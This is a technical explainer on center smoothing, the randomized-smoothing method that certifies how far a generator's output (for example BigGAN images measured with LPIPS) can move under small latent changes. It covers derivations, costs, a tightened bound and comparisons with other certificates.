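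With the default margin of Δ = 0.05 and the numbers above, the center passes if at least 46.7% of the fresh outputs fall in the ball. A ball that holds half of the cloud would almost never fail this test, because the share in a sample of 10,000 typically differs from the true share by about half a percentage point. With fewer than about 1,200 outputs, however, Δ1 alone exceeds 0.05, and the procedure always abstains.

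*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) applied center smoothing to networks that predict the forces on a molecule's atoms, and the smoothed model never abstained in its experiments. These used Δ = 0.05 and α1 = 0.005, with 10,000 samples to find the center and another 10,000 to check it. The lack of abstentions is not evidence that the networks were stable, because the check depends only on the share of outputs in the ball, not on the ball's radius. If a model's outputs are widely scattered, the ball is large but still contains about half of them, so the check passes. The instability then shows up as a large certified radius.

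### From the center to a certificate

Let f̂(x) be the center that passed the check. We now need a radius R̂ such that the ball around f̂(x) holds more than 1/2 + Δ of the cloud around every x′ within ε1. Applying the Gaussian bound in reverse, as before, we find that the ball has to hold at least the share

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε1/σ)

of the cloud around x. To find its radius, we draw m more outputs and measure the distance from f̂(x) to each of them. If we knew the true distribution of these distances, we would take the radius that covers the share p. Since we have only a sample, we ask for the slightly larger share

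q = p + √(ln(1/α2) / (2m)),

where α2 is the allowed failure probability for this step. The measured radius R̂ is the q-quantile of the sampled distances, the value that at least a share q of them do not exceed.

This correction comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all radii at once. We need this because we read the radius off the sample, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to a ball whose radius we fixed before drawing the sample. The probability that, at some radius, the share of sampled distances up to that radius exceeds the true share by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to α2 and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. So with probability at least 1 − α2, the true share at every radius is at least the sampled share minus the correction, and for R̂ this difference is at least p.

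The overlap argument now runs as before, with slightly different balls. Let r̂ be the radius of the smallest ball that holds at least 1/2 + Δ of the cloud around x′. The computed center f̂(x′) comes from the factor-two approximation, so a ball of radius 2r̂ around it holds at least 1/2 − Δ of that cloud. The ball of radius R̂ around f̂(x) holds more than 1/2 + Δ. The two balls share a picture, and the triangle inequality gives

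d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ R̂ + 2r̂ ≤ 3R̂.

The last step uses r̂ ≤ R̂, which holds because the ball around f̂(x) contains at least 1/2 + Δ of the cloud around x′. The certified output radius is therefore ε2 = 3R̂. With an exact method for finding the smallest ball, it would be 2R̂. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α1 − α2 for an x′ on which the same procedure is run and returns a picture.

Unlike the search for the center, the measurement of R̂ requires only one distance per output. With n = 10,000, comparing every two outputs takes about 50 million distances, and the procedure has to keep all the outputs available for the comparison. In the measuring step, we can generate outputs in small batches and discard each picture once we know its distance from the center. Kumar and Goldstein can therefore afford a much larger sample here, by default m = 1,000,000. (For whole images, they also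 use a cheaper way to find the center.)

### An example with numbers

Let Δ = 0.05, ε1 = σ, m = 10,000 and α2 = 0.005. Since Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126,

p = Φ(0.126 + 1) ≈ 0.870.

The correction is √(5.30 / 20,000) ≈ 0.016, so q ≈ 0.886, and R̂ is the 8,862nd smallest of the 10,000 distances from f̂(x). If R̂ is 0.04, the certified output radius is 0.12. With α1 also set to 0.005, the procedure guarantees with 99% probability that changing the latent vector by up to σ moves the smoothed picture by at most 0.12. The 11% of outputs farthest from f̂(x) do not affect this bound, however far away they are.

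If d is the square root of LPIPS, a bound of 0.12 corresponds to 0.0144 on the usual squared scale, and R̂ corresponds to 0.0016.

The share of outputs that the ball must contain rises quickly with the size of the input change. The table gives p and q for several ratios of ε1 to σ, with Δ and α2 as in the example.

| ε1/σ | p | q for m = 10,000 | q for m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.736 |
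| 1 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.9995 | 0.985 |
| 2.5 | 0.996 | above 1 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.999 | above 1 | above 1 |

If q is above 1, no quantile exists and the procedure can't produce a certificate. With 10,000 samples, this happens just beyond ε1 = 2σ. At 2σ, R̂ is about the fifth-largest of the 10,000 distances, so a handful of unusual pictures can determine the bound, even though the center is still insensitive to outliers.

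Raising m to a million helps most at these large ratios. At ε1 = σ, it reduces q by only 0.015. A larger margin Δ increases p. At ε1 = σ, p would be 0.895 with Δ = 0.1 instead of 0.05, and 0.841 with no margin. Kumar and Goldstein recommend making Δ as small as possible without causing the procedure to abstain too often.

A user who wants to certify a larger ε1 can increase σ in proportion, which keeps ε1/σ and hence p the same. But a larger σ spreads the latent vectors further apart, so the pictures in the cloud usually differ more from each other and R̂ grows. Since a smaller σ raises the required share p instead, the σ that gives the smallest bound depends on the generator.

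### Where the noise and the features come in

Center smoothing adds noise only to the generator's latent vector, not to the finished image's pixels or features, and it leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. For the version of BigGAN that Kumar and Goldstein certified, this means adding a random number to each of the latent vector's 128 entries before running the generator. ε1 is therefore a length in latent space, and the Gaussian bound applies to the latent vector.

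In this argument, only the formula for p depends on the shape of the noise. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* shows how to adapt the formula to other kinds of noise by replacing the Gaussian bound with the corresponding bound for each. For example, Laplace noise gives certificates for changes measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. The overlap argument and the factor of three stay the same.

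Feature space enters through the distance d. The procedure uses d to compare the sampled pictures with each other and choose the center, to measure how far later samples are from this center and obtain R̂, and to count how many fresh samples fall into the ball. Each time, the feature network processes finished pictures. If we replaced the square root of LPIPS with the square root of the DreamSim distance, the procedure might choose a different center and would get a different R̂, on a different scale, but the noise, p and q would not change.

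## How is the smoothing run when each output is a whole image?

The search for a center stores all n outputs and compares every pair. This takes little memory and compute if each output is a box around a face, since a box is only four numbers. With whole images and LPIPS, both the memory and the number of comparisons become a problem. For BigGAN, Kumar and Goldstein therefore used Smooth-HD, a variant designed for high-dimensional outputs.

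### Memory and comparisons

The pictures themselves are not the main difficulty. At the usual four bytes per number, the 49,152 numbers of a BigGAN picture take about 0.2 MB, and 2,000 pictures take 0.4 GB. But LPIPS compares features, and there are far more of those. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, explains that the five VGG layers are the ones just before the network's pooling layers. Each pooling layer halves the width and height of the grid. The source code of zea, a software library that includes LPIPS, lists the number of channels in each of the five layers. For a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, this gives:

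| Grid | Channels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 1,048,576 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 524,288 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 262,144 |
| 16 × 16 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 8 × 8 | 512 | 32,768 |
| Total | 1,472 | 1,998,848 |

So the features of one picture come to about 2 million numbers, or 8 MB, which is 40 times the size of the picture. For 2,000 pictures they take up 16 GB, more than the 11 GB on the NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card that Kumar and Goldstein used. A program could store only the pictures and recompute their features when needed, but each picture has to be compared with 1,999 others, so this would take much longer.

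There are 2,000 × 1,999 / 2, or about 2 million, distinct pairs. Each comparison covers 2 million features, so the whole search computes about 4 trillion feature differences. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, and the number of features with the number of pixels. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image has 64 times as many features, which take up about 0.5 GB.

### Smooth-HD step by step

Smooth-HD saves memory and time by considering only a few of the outputs as possible centers:

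1. Draw about 30 noisy copies of the latent vector x and run the generator on them. The resulting pictures are the candidates, and they stay in memory throughout.
2. Compute the sampling error Δ1 as before. For n = 2,000 and α1 = 0.005, it is 0.039.
3. Generate n further pictures in batches.
4. For each picture in a batch, compute the distance to every candidate. Keep these distances and discard the batch.
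5. After the last batch, find each candidate's median distance, meaning the smallest radius at which a ball around the candidate holds at least half of the n pictures. Choose the candidate with the smallest median distance.
6. Generate n fresh pictures, again in batches, and compute the share that falls into the chosen candidate's ball.
7. Apply the same test to this share as in the full search, and either return the candidate or abstain.

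Kumar and Goldstein used n = 2,000 and batches of 150 pictures. The program then stores the features of at most 180 pictures at a time, which takes about 1.4 GB, and needs some more memory to run the two networks. Choosing the center requires 30 × 2,000 = 60,000 distances, which is 33 times fewer than for all pairs, and storing them takes only a quarter of a megabyte. Doubling n now doubles the number of distances instead of quadrupling it.

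With two samples of only 2,000 pictures each, the procedure would abstain roughly a quarter of the time at the default margin of Δ = 0.05. That margin requires at least 48.9% of the fresh pictures to fall into the ball. The expected share is about 50%, but it typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points. Kumar and Goldstein give Δ = 0.8 for the BigGAN experiment, which must be a misprint, because 1/2 + Δ has to be a probability and would be 1.3.

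They probably meant Δ = 0.08. The required share is then 45.9%, and the procedure almost never abstains. This value would also explain why they tested ratios ε1/σ of 1 and 1.5 for BigGAN but went up to 2 in other experiments. At a ratio of 2, with 10,000 samples for measuring the radius, the required quantile q is 1.002, so no certificate is possible.

### Why 30 candidates are enough

The full search considers all 2,000 sampled outputs as centers, but 30 candidates can be enough because the proof only requires one of them to fall in a particular ball. This is the smallest ball that holds at least 1/2 + Δ1 of the true cloud of outputs around x, and its radius is r̂. As in the full search, a candidate in this ball very probably has a median distance of at most 2r̂, or 2γr̂ under the relaxed triangle inequality. The chosen candidate's median distance is no larger than that candidate's.

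Each candidate is an independent draw from the cloud and misses the ball with a probability of less than one half. The probability that all 30 miss it is therefore below

2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.93 × 10⁻⁹,

about one in a billion. With Δ1 = 0.039, each candidate misses with a probability of at most 0.461, and the probability that all of them miss is below one in ten billion.

Kumar and Goldstein's theorem for Smooth-HD omits this probability. It should be added to the allowed failure probability α1, but α1 is 0.005, more than five million times larger, so the omission makes no practical difference. With only ten candidates it would matter, since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001, a fifth of α1. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the images or the length of the latent vector, so 30 candidates are also enough for a much larger generator.

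### What a certificate costs

To certify the output for a latent vector, we also have to measure the radius R̂ around the chosen picture, for which Kumar and Goldstein used m = 10,000 samples in the BigGAN experiment. The whole procedure then takes about 14,000 runs of the generator:

| Stage | Generator runs | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing candidates | 30 | none |
| Choosing the center | 2,000 | 60,000 |
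| Checking it on fresh pictures | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Measuring R̂ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 14,030 | 72,000 |

Smooth-HD does not reduce the number of generator runs. The full search with the same n and m would take 14,000 runs, but it would compute 2 million distances to choose the center. Each image also has to go through VGG once.

Kumar and Goldstein needed about three minutes per latent vector, or almost 80 images per second. At that speed, their default sample sizes of n = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000 would take more than three and a half hours per vector. The smaller samples they used are a reasonable compromise, since at ε1 = σ the larger m lowers the required quantile only slightly.

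A user who wants the smoothed picture without a certificate can skip the measurement of R̂. Producing the picture still takes 4,030 generator runs, or just under a minute on the same card, while the base model needs one run. The user can't run the base model instead and quote the certificate, because the certificate applies to the smoothed model's outputs. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the heavy computation smoothed models require as an obstacle to real-time use. A generator that needs many steps per picture, as most diffusion models do, multiplies the computation further.

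We can use one set of measured distances for several input radii. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality holds for all radii of the ball at once, so for a fixed σ we can read off a different quantile for each ε1 without drawing new samples or increasing the failure probability α2. Kumar and Goldstein instead increased σ in proportion to ε1, which requires new images for each ε1.

### Why the output is one of the sampled pictures

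Choosing the center from 30 random candidates avoids the problems that an average causes in whichever space it is taken. Averaging pixel values blurs any details that are not in the same place in every picture. The same thing happens in image restoration, where a network trained to minimise squared error learns to return the average of the clean images that fit a noisy one. *Beyond MMSE* (2026) calls the resulting oversmoothing well known and shows examples that lack fine textures and sharp edges.

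A blurred picture would probably also be a poor center for a ball measured with LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues observed that distances based on deep features seem more sensitive to blur than SSIM, an older measure of image similarity. The blurred average of many sharp pictures may therefore be far from all of them, so the ball around it would have to be large.

As already mentioned, there may be no picture whose features equal the average of the pictures' features. The features of all possible pictures form a surface in feature space. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* notes that this surface has at most as many dimensions as a picture has pixel values. For BigGAN, that means at most 49,152 dimensions in a feature space of about 2 million, so almost every point of feature space lies off the surface. The average of different pictures' features always lies off it, because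 the average no longer has length 1 at every position.

Unlike a generator, which has to return a picture, the classifier in that paper can work with such points. It labels an image by the nearest of several learned prototypes, so it needs only the distance to each one.

Averaging the noisy latent vectors gives approximately x, and running the generator on x gives the base model's output, which can still change suddenly when x changes slightly.

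A sampled picture avoids these problems, but it comes from a latent vector some distance from x. The noise vector's typical length is 11σ, which is about 11 times the largest change that the certificate covers when ε1/σ is 1, and about 7 times when it is 1.5. The smoothed picture can therefore differ noticeably from the base model's picture even if the certified output radius is small.

Adding the base model's own picture f(x) as a 31st candidate seems to be a simple improvement on Smooth-HD as published. An extra candidate can only lower the smallest median distance, so the proof still holds if we apply the same rule at every x′. If the features change almost linearly over the range of the noise, the LPIPS distance from f(x) to a picture in the cloud is on average half the distance between two pictures in the cloud. The procedure would then usually choose f(x), which would remove the smoothing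 error and could also reduce R̂. Where the generator jumps near x, f(x) may be an unusual picture with a large median distance, and the procedure would choose another candidate.

With or without this addition, a second smoothing run on the same latent vector x draws new candidates and may return a different picture. The certificate also limits this variation. Because x is within ε1 of itself, the pictures from two runs are at most ε2 apart, with the same probability as for any other x′.

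### The factor of ten

The bound for LPIPS follows from the overlap argument, with the constant γ of the relaxed triangle inequality included wherever the argument compares two pictures by way of a third. Let f̂(x) and f̂(x′) be the pictures that Smooth-HD returns for x and x′, and let r̂ now be the radius of the smallest ball that contains at least 1/2 + Δ of the cloud around x′.

By the argument for the 30 candidates, a ball of radius 2γr̂ around f̂(x′) holds at least 1/2 − Δ of the cloud around x′. As before, this ball shares some picture y with the ball of radius R̂ around f̂(x). Going from f̂(x) to f̂(x′) through y gives

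d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ γ (d(f̂(x), y) + d(y, f̂(x′))) ≤ γ (R̂ + 2γr̂) ≤ γ (1 + 2γ) R̂.

The last step uses r̂ ≤ R̂, which holds for the same reason as before. With γ = 1, the bound is the familiar 3R̂. LPIPS has γ = 2, so the certified output radius is

ε2 = 2 (1 + 4) R̂ = 10R̂.

### A factor of nine from the same run

Kumar and Goldstein give a bound of 10R̂, but we can prove a slightly smaller one from the same samples. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, uses the fact that LPIPS is a squared Euclidean distance between weighted features, a form that *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) also gives. The square root of LPIPS therefore obeys the ordinary triangle inequality.

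Suppose that we replace every LPIPS distance in a finished run with its square root. A larger distance still has a larger root, so the order of the distances stays the same. The same candidate has the smallest median distance, the same fresh pictures fall into its ball, and the procedure abstains in the same cases. The q-quantile of the new distances comes from the same picture as before, and its value is √R̂ instead of R̂. We therefore have a valid run of center smoothing for the square root of LPIPS, and the bound for an ordinary metric applies:

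√d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ 3√R̂.

Squaring both sides gives

d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ 9R̂.

If R̂ is 0.04, for example, the certified output radius falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Anyone with a published bound of 10R̂ can multiply it by 0.9 without running the generator again.

The published proof loses this tenth when it combines two steps of unequal size. In LPIPS units, the step from f̂(x) to y is at most R̂ and the step from y to f̂(x′) is at most 4R̂. The relaxed inequality bounds the total by 2(R̂ + 4R̂) = 10R̂, while adding the square roots and squaring the sum gives (√R̂ + √(4R̂))² = 9R̂. When the proof uses the relaxed inequality earlier, inside the small ball, both methods give the same bound because both steps have the same limit r̂.

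The same derivation works for DreamSim, whose cosine distance is half a squared Euclidean distance. In both cases, the factor is nine mostly because the result is stated on a squared scale. On the square-root scale, the factor is three, as for any other metric.

Part of it also comes from choosing the center from a sample. If we could find the exact center of the smallest ball, the factor on the square-root scale would be two, and the bound on LPIPS would be 4R̂, with R̂ measured around that center.

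## What did the tests show, and how tight are the bounds?

Kumar and Goldstein tested Smooth-HD on a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. They drew fifty random latent vectors and certified each one for input radii ε1 of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, using two noise levels for each radius, σ = ε1 and σ = ε1/1.5. At about three minutes per run on one consumer graphics card, the 500 runs would take about 25 hours.

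### Results for BigGAN

For each combination, Kumar and Goldstein plotted the median certified output radius ε2 and the median smoothing error over the fifty vectors. The smoothing error is the LPIPS distance between the base model's picture and the smoothed model's picture for the same latent vector. They discuss the trends in these curves without quoting values. Both medians rise with ε1, and the smoothing error stays well below the certified radius. In their sample pictures, the smoothed output looks much like the original.

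The low smoothing error makes the smoothed generator more useful, but the gap between the two curves is not evidence of a strong certificate. We should expect at least a tenfold gap for any generator whose output doesn't jump near x. The base model's picture comes from the middle of the noise cloud, so it is usually no farther from the chosen picture than most of the cloud is. The smoothing error should therefore be below the measured radius R̂, and ε2 is ten times R̂.

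The certified radius grows faster with ε1 than in the other experiments. Kumar and Goldstein attribute this to the factor of ten, compared with three elsewhere. The squared scale of LPIPS probably contributes too. If the features change almost linearly over such short distances, multiplying both ε1 and σ by five multiplies the LPIPS bound by 25, but its square root only by five.

BigGAN needed no special preparation for the noise, although classifiers usually need it because they have to recognise corrupted photographs. If the entries of a latent vector are standard normal, adding noise with σ = 0.05 only raises their standard deviation from 1 to 1.001. A noisy latent vector is therefore almost the same as an ordinary random draw, and BigGAN turns it into an ordinary picture.

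### How large is an input radius of 0.05?

Two independent latent vectors with 128 standard normal entries are typically √256 = 16 apart. The largest certified change, 0.05, is about 0.3% of that distance. Users of BigGAN often draw the entries with a smaller variance, which gives better but less varied pictures. Halving the standard deviation reduces the typical distance to 8, and the certified change is then about 0.6% of it.

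A single latent vector has a length of about 11.3, and the certified change is at most 0.44% of that. In *JIVE*, the steps that gave clearly different pictures were just under 5% of the starting latent's length, or about ten times as large in relative terms. Those steps were in a different model, and BigGAN may react differently. Still, the experiment covers only very small changes and does not show protection against an attacker who can move the latent vector by a few percent.

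Kumar and Goldstein say they certified smaller radii here because the latent space has only 128 dimensions, far fewer than the image inputs in their other tests. That can't be the whole reason, because in one of those other tests the attacker changes 256 measurements, only twice as many numbers, and the input radius goes up to 1. The typical length of a random vector grows with the square root of the number of entries, so doubling the entries would justify a radius 1.4 times as large, not 20 times. The scale of the measurements and the steepness of the generator must also matter.

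### The misprinted margin

The margin Δ = 0.8, probably a misprint for 0.08, appears in both the published version and the preprint by Kumar and Goldstein. With Δ = 0.08, p and q are:

| ε1/σ | p | q for m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.902 |
| 1.5 | 0.956 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.986 | 1.002 |

The measured radius is then the distance that covers about 90% of the sampled pictures at the first ratio and 97% at the second.

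The face-detection test supports this inference. It also used 10,000 samples to measure the radius, but it kept the default Δ = 0.05 and included a ratio of 2. With those settings q is 0.9995, so a certificate is just possible, but any Δ above about 0.055 would have ruled it out. The absence of that ratio from the BigGAN test therefore suggests that its Δ was larger than the default. This doesn't show that Δ was exactly 0.08, but a dropped zero is the simplest explanation of the printed value. If the true value was slightly different, p and q would change by about a percentage point and the conclusions below would still hold.

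### Boxes and other outputs

The certificates are easier to interpret for the face detector. Kumar and Goldstein ran a standard detector, MTCNN, on fifty photographs of celebrities and certified the box it draws around a face, for input radii from 0.1 to 0.5. With σ = ε1/2, the median certified radius stayed below 0.2 throughout. For at least half of the photographs, then, the box for any version changed within the input radius overlaps the original box by at least 80%. Since the factor is three here, R̂ must have been below 0.067, which means that nearly all the boxes for noisy copies of a typical photograph overlapped the chosen box by more than 93%. This guarantee is useful in practice, and it comes from a detector that was already very stable under noise.

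Kumar and Goldstein also certified total variation distance for two kinds of small network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and tiny colour photographs (CIFAR-10). One kind compresses an image to 256 numbers and rebuilds it. The other reconstructs an image from 256 measurements, and the attacker changes the measurements. For comparison with the bounds, they give maximum possible distances of 1,458 for the digits and 5,766 for the photographs.

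These maxima are a poor reference for judging the certified distances. They are half the true values, because they assume that neighbouring pixels of the difference image differ by at most 1. Pixels in that image range from −1 to 1, so neighbours can differ by 2. Only a pair of opposite checkerboards reaches the true maxima, so a certified distance can be a small fraction of the maximum and still allow a large visible change.

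Kumar and Goldstein also tested versions of these networks trained without noise. Both the smoothing error and the certified radius were worse, though the certificates remained nontrivial. They repeated the tests with the angle between two outputs as the distance and found similar trends.

### Comparison with averaging

The closest thing to a competitor in the original experiments is mean smoothing, which returns the average of the outputs on noisy copies. For the Euclidean distance between images there is a known bound on how far this average can move:

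(max ‖f‖₂ + min ‖f‖₂) · erf(ε1 / (2√2 σ)).

Here max ‖f‖₂ and min ‖f‖₂ are the largest and smallest output lengths, and erf is the error function. Its value in this formula is the share of the noise cloud around x that doesn't overlap with the cloud around x′, which is 0.68 at ε1 = 2σ.

An image with d pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length between 0 and √d, so the bound is 0.68√d. This gives 19.04 for the digits (784 pixel values) and 37.69 for the colour photographs (3,072). Kumar and Goldstein's certificates from center smoothing were below these numbers at every input radius they tested.

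This baseline is easy to beat. Two images of digits can be at most 28 apart, so a bound of 19.04 excludes only the most extreme changes. The comparison does show that there is some value in measuring how the network behaves around the particular input, as center smoothing does, because the baseline uses only the range of the network's outputs.

The comparison covers only one ratio of ε1 to σ. At ε1 = σ the baseline would fall to 10.7 and 21.2, and with enough noise it would approach zero, because the averages for x and x′ would become nearly identical blurs. The two methods also return different pictures, and those need comparing as well as the bounds. The baseline doesn't apply to LPIPS. An average of feature vectors would satisfy a similar bound, but it isn't a picture, which is what a generator has to return.

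### Where the slack comes from

A bound is tight if an attacker can almost reach it. Testing this for BigGAN would mean searching for the latent vector within ε1 of x that moves the smoothed picture most, and comparing that distance with ε2. Kumar and Goldstein report no such attack. Each smoothed picture takes 4,030 generator runs, so a search with 1,000 steps would need about 14 hours on their graphics card for a single latent vector.

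We can calculate the slack for an imaginary generator simple enough to know exactly. Suppose that only one direction in latent space affects the picture, and that the weighted features move in proportion to the step in this direction. Let σ = ε1, and choose the units so that a step of length ε1 in this direction changes LPIPS by 1. The distribution of outputs is symmetric, so the exact smoothed picture also moves by 1, which is the most an attacker can achieve. The table shows the steps of the proof from this value to the certified radius, with Δ = 0.08 and m = 10,000.

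| Stage | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Largest actual change | 1 |
| Radius of the ball that holds half of the shifted cloud | 1.1 |
| Radius required by the Gaussian bound | 2.0 |
| Radius with the margin Δ and the sampling correction | 2.7 |
| Bound from the overlap argument, with exact centers | 10.9 |
| Bound with approximate centers | 24.6 |
| Bound with the published factor of ten | 27.3 |

If we knew the generator, we could use a ball of radius 1.1 around the clean picture, since that ball holds half of the cloud around x′. The Gaussian bound uses only the share of the cloud around x that falls in the ball, so we have to allow for the worst possible arrangement and require that share to be 84%, which raises the radius to 2.0. The margin and the finite sample then raise the required share to 90% and the radius to 2.7.

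The overlap argument loosens the bound the most. It guarantees only that two balls share at least one picture, so we have to allow for balls that barely touch, with their centers two radii apart, even though the balls in this example overlap almost completely. This allowance loosens the LPIPS bound by a factor of four, and the approximate center and the relaxed triangle inequality raise that factor to nine and then ten.

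More samples and a smaller margin could lower the final bound by at most about a quarter, by reducing the measured radius from 2.7 to 2.0. An exact method for finding the center would help more, by reducing the factor from ten to four.

Ghazanfari and colleagues are therefore right that the bound is loose, at least for a generator like this one. The approximate triangle inequality, which they blame, accounts only for the step from 24.6 to 27.3. On the square-root scale, where the ordinary triangle inequality holds, the published bound is still about five times the largest actual change.

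### Many directions instead of one

The result is very different if all 128 directions change the picture equally. The attacker takes one step of length σ, but the noise moves the latent vector in every direction at once, and its squared length is about 128σ². The cloud of pictures is then much wider than anything the attacker can add. In the same units as before:

| | One direction | 128 equal directions |
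|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the exact smoothed picture | 1 | 1 |
| Typical distance between the pictures that Smooth-HD returns for x and x′ | about 1 | about 196 |
| Measured radius R̂ | 2.7 | about 260 |
| Certified radius 10R̂ | 27 | about 2,600 |

The second row is large on the right because Smooth-HD returns one of 30 random candidates. Even the best of them is far from the middle of the cloud in 128 dimensions, and a second run picks a different one. Two runs on the same latent vector would differ by about 195, and the attack adds only 1. The certified radius is about 13 times the actual variation between returned pictures and 2,600 times the attack's contribution.

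Adding the base model's own picture as a candidate would remove nearly all of the random variation here and reduce the certified radius to about 1,500. But most of the slack would remain, because the ball would still have to contain pictures from all over the cloud.

Real generators fall between these extremes. Wang and Ponce found that a few directions account for most of the change in the image in the GANs they tested, including BigGAN, so the first column is the better guide. It is still only a rough guide, because the image also changes slightly along many other directions and the features are not exactly linear.

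The two examples also help explain why Kumar and Goldstein found, in all their experiments, that a higher ratio of ε1 to σ gave a smaller certified radius. They suggest that less noise makes the cloud of outputs more compact, and that this outweighs the effect of the higher quantile. In our examples, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.5 lowers the bound from 27 to 21 with one direction, and from about 2,600 to 1,200 with 128. With many directions, the distances from the center are all similar, so moving from the 90% to the 97% quantile offsets little of the reduction from the smaller σ.

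### Later tests of center smoothing

One published test gives numbers for a distance of the same type as LPIPS. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, applied center smoothing to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's decision. An attacker might try to change such a map without changing the decision, for example to hide what the classifier relied on. Wang and Kong used a classifier of handwritten digits trained to keep its maps stable, and set σ = ε1. They measured distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two maps.

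This distance is 0 for maps that point in the same direction, 1 for maps at a right angle and 2 for opposite maps. The certified radius rose from 1.207 at the smallest input radius to 1.998 at the largest, which excludes practically nothing. Wang and Kong consider only cosines between 0 and 1, so any value above 1 is trivial for them. They conclude that the bound can be too loose for their purpose.

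Part of this looseness is avoidable. If they used the full factor of ten, the measured radii were only 0.12 to 0.20, which means that most maps in each cloud were fairly similar to the chosen one. The angle itself obeys the ordinary triangle inequality, and it puts any set of distances in the same order as the cosine distance does. We can therefore convert each measured radius to an angle, multiply it by three and convert back:

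| ε1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published bound | 1.207 | 1.729 | 1.843 | 1.907 | 1.998 |
| Bound through the angle | 0.92 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

The improvement is substantial, but only the first value drops below 1. Even that value guarantees only that two maps are slightly less than a right angle apart, which is of little use.

The arithmetic of this test also applies to LPIPS, because both distances are, up to a constant, squared Euclidean distances between feature vectors. A measured radius of a tenth of the scale is enough to make the certificate empty, even though the cloud looks compact. For BigGAN, R̂ therefore has to be well below a tenth of the LPIPS distance between clearly different pictures. The measured radii don't carry over to BigGAN, because an attribution map depends on how a classifier's output responds to each pixel, and this response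 can change abruptly where the output changes smoothly. The input radii were also ten times as large as for BigGAN and were in pixel space.

Researchers have also developed stronger certificates for segmentation, where a network assigns a label to every pixel. Kumar and Goldstein had recommended center smoothing for this task because it certifies the whole segmentation at once. Certifying each pixel separately accumulates uncertainty and leaves some pixels without a label. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) note that center smoothing can in principle bound how many labels an attacker can change if the distance is the number of differing labels.

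Schuchardt and colleagues use a different noise distribution for each region of the output, adding little noise to the nearby part of the input and more to distant parts. The network stays accurate because a pixel's label depends mostly on its surroundings. The certificate takes into account that an attacker who wants to change many labels has to spread a limited change over the whole image. On segmentation, they report both higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than existing certificates.

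This advantage requires an output made of separate labels that one can certify and count, with each label depending mainly on a known part of the input. A generator with LPIPS meets neither condition. A single entry of a latent vector can change the whole picture, so an attacker doesn't have to divide the change among regions. The segmentation results are a reason to use a more specialised method for segmentation, but they are not evidence about how loose the LPIPS bound is.

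## What other guarantees can smoothing give about images and their features?

The overlap argument causes most of the looseness in center smoothing's guarantee. Other methods use the Gaussian bound without this argument. Their guarantees can be much tighter, but don't cover the image that a smoothed generator returns.

### Asking a yes/no question

As mentioned earlier, the Gaussian bound applies directly to the question whether a noisy output lies within a tolerance t of a fixed reference image, such as the base model's own picture for the latent vector x. Suppose that 98% of the outputs around x pass this test. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05, the share that passes around any x′ at a distance of σ is at least

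Φ(2.05 − 1) ≈ 0.85.

At a distance of σ/2 the share is at least 94%, and it stays above one half up to about 2.05σ. As the distance grows, the guaranteed share falls but the tolerance remains t.

The reference never changes, so the argument doesn't depend on the triangle inequality. Even a general-purpose model's rating of two images shown together would work, as long as the reference always comes first.

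The 98% has to be a lower bound on the true share. Because the question is fixed before sampling, we can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality for shares close to 1. If 9,800 of 10,000 outputs pass, the true share is at least 97.6% with 99.5% confidence. The guaranteed share at a distance of σ is then 84% instead of 85%.

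This guarantee applies to a random output. A user who receives x′, adds noise and runs the generator once gets a picture within t of the reference with probability at least 84%. Otherwise the picture may be arbitrarily different. The user can't filter out the bad pictures, because the reference comes from x and the user has only x′. Center smoothing solves this problem because it computes its picture from x′ alone.

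Every certificate from center smoothing includes a yes/no guarantee. With Δ = 0.08, more than 58% of the random pictures around x′ lie within R̂ of the smoothed picture for x, but the smoothed picture for x′ is only guaranteed to lie within 10R̂ of the one for x.

The Gaussian bound also gives an upper limit on probabilities. An event with probability p around x has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ) around x′. Figueiredo and colleagues use both the lower and upper limits. They divide the output space into regions and compute, for each region, an interval that contains the probability of landing there after any change up to a given length. The upper limit can be used to bound how often unwanted pictures appear. If 0.1% of the outputs around x set off a detector for unwanted content, at most 1.8% do so around any x′ within σ of x.

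*Robustness Certification for Structured Prediction with General Inputs via Safe Region Modeling* (Shao, Wang and Yan, 2023) gives certificates for semimetric output spaces. A semimetric is symmetric and is zero only between identical points, but it need not obey the triangle inequality. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, the method starts from the same enclosing ball as center smoothing, assigns 1 to outputs inside the ball and 0 to all others, and then applies the usual bound for classifiers. This amounts to the yes/no question above, with the center of the ball as the reference.

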